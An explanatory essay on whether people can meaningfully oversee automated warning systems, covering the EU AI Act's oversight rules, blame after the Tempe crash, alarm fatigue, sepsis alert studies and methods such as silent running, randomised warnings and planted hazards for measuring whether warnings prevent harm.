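Once it applies, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act leaves most of the rules for cars and aircraft to separate laws.

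Article 14 suggests considering whether an operator who ignored a warning could have done anything useful with it, though it doesn't settle who is liable. The alarm in Tempe sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late for the operator to do anything useful.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people with little control over an automated system tend to absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The aftermath in Tempe partly fits her description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. But the operator had been looking away from the road for a third of the drive, so some of the blame was her own.

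A fair division of responsibility would hold an operator accountable for ignoring warnings that come in time, are usually right and call for something she has the power to do. If 99 of every 100 alarms on her console are false and she dismisses the real one, the company that set the alarm threshold should answer for much of the resulting harm, because it could have calculated how she would probably respond.

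Permission prompts raise the same problem. A user who approves a destructive command has formally made the decision, but a company that knows people catch about 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts would struggle to argue that her approval was a real safeguard. With automatic checks, the company can't cite the user's approval for most commands, because she never sees them. It is also harder to say who was at fault when the classifier lets a dangerous command through, and advising users to review high-stakes changes themselves shifts part of the responsibility back to them.

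## Testing whether the warnings prevent harm

A company that blames an operator for ignoring a warning should first be able to show that its warnings prevent harm. Accurate forecasts aren't enough evidence, because a correct forecast may come too late or reach an operator who no longer trusts the system. The company has to measure how much harm the warnings prevent, which is difficult because when an operator acts on a warning and no accident follows, the company can't observe what would have happened without it.

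### Five measures

Suppose one operator in the constructed yard supervises ten trucks for 1,000 eight-hour shifts, during which 500 hazards arise. The table compares a sensitive warning system, which has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, with a strict one, which has a rate of 0.01 percent. It assumes that the operator has learned to ignore most of the sensitive system's warnings and that 90 percent of her responses avert the harm.

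| Measure | Sensitive system | Strict system |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, counting only warnings early enough to use | 99% | 82% |
| Warnings per operator-hour | 6.3 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value | 1% | 45% |
| Share of true warnings acted on | 20% | 80% |
| Share of harm averted | 18% | 59% |

The sensitive system has the better hit rate but prevents less than a third as much harm, so a buyer who compared only hit rates would choose the wrong system.

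Hospital alerts for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, show how misleading the first four measures can be. A hit rate means little without the lead time. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested a model from Epic, a maker of electronic patient records, in two emergency departments. The median lead time was 0 minutes, so about half the time the model gave no advance notice.

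A low false-alarm rate can still mean a heavy workload. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) reported a false-alarm rate of 4.7 percent, which meant a median of nearly ten false alerts a day in one emergency department. Only 5.8 percent of the alerts were true.

The positive predictive value depends on what the tester counts as one warning. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Depending on the hospital system, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis during their stay. But when Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold separately, only 2 to 4 percent were followed by sepsis within four hours. A nurse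 who sees every alert experiences something closer to the lower rate.

Testers also have to decide what counts as acting on a warning. Clicking "acknowledge" is easy to record but may change nothing for the patient. Even by that lenient standard, staff at one large health system acted on only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

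Few studies test whether warnings prevent harm. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis warnings, only three of which examined how the warnings affected patients.

### How a good warning destroys its own evidence

Suppose 100 hazards arise in the hypothetical yard, and the system warns of 90 of them and also gives 100 false alarms. The company checks its logs and counts a warning as correct if a collision followed it. One operator ignores every warning, while another averts 90 percent of the collisions the system warns her about.

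| | Ignores the warnings | Acts on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after a warning | 90 | 9 |
| Collisions without a warning | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent hit rate | 90% | 47% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 47% | 5% |

The second operator has 19 collisions instead of 100, yet the system looks far worse in her logs. If the company retrains the software on those logs, the 81 averted collisions will count as harmless, and the software may stop warning operators in similar situations.

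The company can correct part of this error by checking the camera recordings and counting a warning as correct if there was a real hazard, whether or not a collision followed. But even then, a smaller share of an imperfect system's warnings will be true when the operator is skilled, because skilled operators keep many hazards from arising and so lower the base rate. *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) showed this for simple yes-or-no warnings and then demonstrated it in an experiment.

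For example, suppose the trucks meet 10,100 situations, of which 100 will become hazards unless the operator acts beforehand. The system has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A novice does nothing beforehand, so she gets 90 true warnings and 100 false ones, which means 47 percent of her warnings are true. An expert slows the trucks before busy corners and prevents 90 of the 100 hazards. She gets 9 true warnings and about 101 false ones, so only 8 percent of her warnings are true, even though the software is the same.

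The expert is therefore right to doubt each alarm more than the novice does. A company that compared yards by positive predictive value would conclude that its best operator had the worst system. If it removed her warnings, she would lose the nine about hazards she did not foresee, which are probably the ones she needs most.

In hospitals, an alert can also affect the records used to judge whether it was correct. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can cause a false alarm to be counted as a correct warning. They thought the effect was probably small in their study, because the recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed after the hospitals introduced the new model, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

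### Four ways to recover the evidence

The simplest remedy is silent running, in which the system makes forecasts but shows them to nobody, and the company compares them with what happens. This costs little money but takes time. It can't measure how operators respond to warnings, and operators still prevent some hazards on their own.

Silent testing also means that software may predict an injury without warning anyone who could prevent it. This is easiest to defend before a system enters service, when operators would have had no warnings anyway. Wong and colleagues write that testing both Epic models silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. The yard company could limit the risk by leaving the automatic brakes on and silencing only the messages to the operator.

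A company can turn silent running into an experiment by randomly choosing which warnings to show the operator and which to withhold. It then compares the harm in the two groups, counting ignored warnings as shown. Differences in weather, workload and skill tend to even out between the groups, so a difference in harm is probably due to the warnings.

Withholding warnings at random is ethical only while people have real doubts about whether the warnings help. Such doubts are often reasonable, since false alarms can also cause harm. A company could release every warning of a likely death and randomise only those near the threshold for issuing a warning, but the results would then apply only to borderline cases. When single warnings are randomised, operators also learn that the system may stay silent about a danger it has detected, which changes the behaviour being tested. Randomising whole shifts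 or yards avoids this but usually requires more data.

Accidents are also too rare for most companies to run such an experiment. The yard company would have to record about 75 collisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that warnings halve the number of collisions. It would do better to count near misses, assuming that whatever reduces them also reduces collisions.

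Simulating what would have happened without the warning puts nobody at risk. Engineers can take the log of an averted collision, remove the operator's stop command and calculate whether the truck would have hit the person. The calculation is fairly reliable for the truck's braking, but less so for the person, who might have jumped aside.

Simulating a hospital without its alerts is even harder. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), a preprint on Epic's model in a single health system, used records from before the alerts to predict how patients would have fared without them.

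Based on earlier records, 1.82 percent of patients were predicted to die while the alerts were live, from late August to late December 2024, but 1.21 percent did. That is a very large effect for an alert. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, which is surprising if the alerts worked by speeding up treatment. The earlier records included a full winter and the alert period did not, so the patients may have been less ill in ways the prediction didn't capture.

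When a company plants a hazard itself, it knows that the hazard was there. It can push a dummy into a truck's path and check whether the software warns the operator, whether the operator responds and whether the truck stops. Anthropic did something similar when it planted dangerous commands among its permission prompts. However, an operator dealing with a dummy isn't watching for real people. Frequent tests may also make operators unusually alert, or lead them to mistake a real alarm for a drill. Planting hazards also involves some deception. It would be fair to tell operators that tests will happen but not when, and to use the results to judge the system rather than punish individuals.

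### What hospitals have learned from sepsis alerts

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 percent, although it gave alerts in 18 percent of all stays. About 12 percent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

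Most of the model's correct warnings could not have helped much either, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it identified.

Epic had reported much better results. One of the researchers explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The results also depend on when the predictions are made. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model was 87 percent successful at identifying high-risk patients overall, but only 53 percent successful before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Its predictions had relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

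The second version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored a patient with sepsis above one without 82 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the old model. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, its warnings had a median lead time of 1.9 to 10.3 hours and typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first recorded response. Those medians include only the cases it caught. The study was not designed to show whether fewer patients died.

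The most encouraging results came from TREWS, a warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports that the system caught 82 percent of sepsis cases. Staff entered an assessment for 89 percent of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of those. A companion study, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if it went unconfirmed for longer.

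That comparison doesn't prove that the alerts saved lives, because patients weren't randomly assigned to get a quick response. Suppose that alerts and quick responses have no effect, and that 10 percent of patients with typical symptoms die, compared with 20 percent of those with unclear symptoms. Doctors recognise typical cases more easily, so they confirm a larger share of those alerts quickly. Patients who got a quick response would then die less often, even though it didn't help them.

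| Symptoms | Confirmed quickly | Deaths | Not confirmed quickly | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Unclear | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
| All | 1,200 | 160 (13.3%) | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |

Patients whose warnings get a quick response may die less often even if the response itself does not help them. The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only using what the records contained. A quick response may also indicate a well-staffed ward, which helps patients in other ways. The bias could equally run the other way if doctors respond fastest to the patients most likely to die.

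*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2025; summarised by Critical Care Reviews) is the largest randomised test, covering 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple rule rather than a learned forecast. It fired when a patient showed two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. At first the alerts ran on every ward without being shown to staff. The researchers then made them visible to one group of wards after another, in random order.

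Before adjustment, 3.2 percent of patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible and 3.1 percent when they were silent. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with visible alerts (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 23 percent). The adjustment makes such a difference because the visible alerts came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the patients who had them were more likely to have the virus or weakened immune systems. The result is good evidence of a benefit, but it depends on the adjustment being right.

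The trial also shows that staff can acknowledge a warning without acting on it. Nurses acknowledged the visible alerts for 73 percent of the patients who triggered them, but only 14 percent of those patients had a lactate test, a standard check for sepsis, within 12 hours. The figure for patients with silent alerts was 10 percent. Visible alerts may also have increased some harms. Even after adjustment, emergency calls for patients in collapse, new dialysis and infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile* were all more common in that group.

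Smaller trials mostly measure how quickly patients are treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which an alert to doctors and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the following four weeks, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. In a Thai trial, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60 to 68 percent, but the median time fell by only four minutes, a change unlikely to save many lives.

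Hospitals often publicise weaker evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* (2026) describes an alert used in 11 hospitals to detect general deterioration in patients. After the hospitals introduced it, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, and emergency teams attended many more of these patients. The extra visits make a benefit plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

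### Testing for hazards that almost never happen

A yard truck that has never missed a hazard in testing may still miss some in service. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

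With no misses in 300 tests, the miss rate could still be about 1 percent, because a system that misses 1 in 100 hazards has a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1 percent, the company would need 3,000 tests without a miss. At ten planted hazards a week, 300 tests take 30 weeks and 3,000 take nearly six years. A single miss in 300 tests raises the highest plausible miss rate to about 1.6 percent.

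Only real or planted hazards count as tests of the miss rate, and they have to resemble the ones the truck will meet. The conformal limit on misses has the same requirement. If the company pushes the same dummy out from behind the same trailer 300 times on dry days, it learns almost nothing about rain or about the steel pipes that the sensors can't detect. Simulation can supply thousands of varied tests, but any error in the simulator affects all of them.

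The rule also applies to accidents over time. If the yard has had no collisions in a year, the true rate could still be as high as three a year.

### What an assessor should ask for

Before accepting a claim that a system warns in time, an assessor should ask for the following evidence:

- A definition of the hazard and of the moment it begins, fixed before the test. The dispute over Epic's billing codes shows how much depends on it.
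- The share of all hazards that operators learned of early enough to act, with slow operators included. Testers should count the cases they excluded. At the Michigan hospital, Wong and colleagues left out 30 percent of sepsis cases because the patients had no blood count in the first hour, when the model is unreliable without one. If the model caught none of those, its hit rate there was about 42 percent, not 60.
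- The number of warnings per operator-hour and the share that were true, measured where the buyer will use the system. The score at which Epic's second model caught 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong.
- A record of what operators did after true and false warnings, and of what they did when the system was silent.
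- A comparison of harm with and without the warnings, preferably randomised. If that was impossible, the maker should explain why and show results from planted hazards.
- The number of real or planted hazards in the test, with the highest miss rate that the results still allow.

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis warning program from the company Bayesian Health based on its overall performance, although the program had failed its own preset test. Physicians had reviewed the possible cases without knowing how a preliminary computer check had classified them, which is a good way to define the hazard. The program flagged 185 of 233 cases, or 79.4 percent, and 11.7 percent of its flags were correct. The test required the lower end of the confidence interval for the share of cases flagged to exceed 80 percent.

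The study counted a flag as a hit if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis began. The FDA's published summary doesn't include the number of flags that came before the onset, or whether any patient did better because of one.
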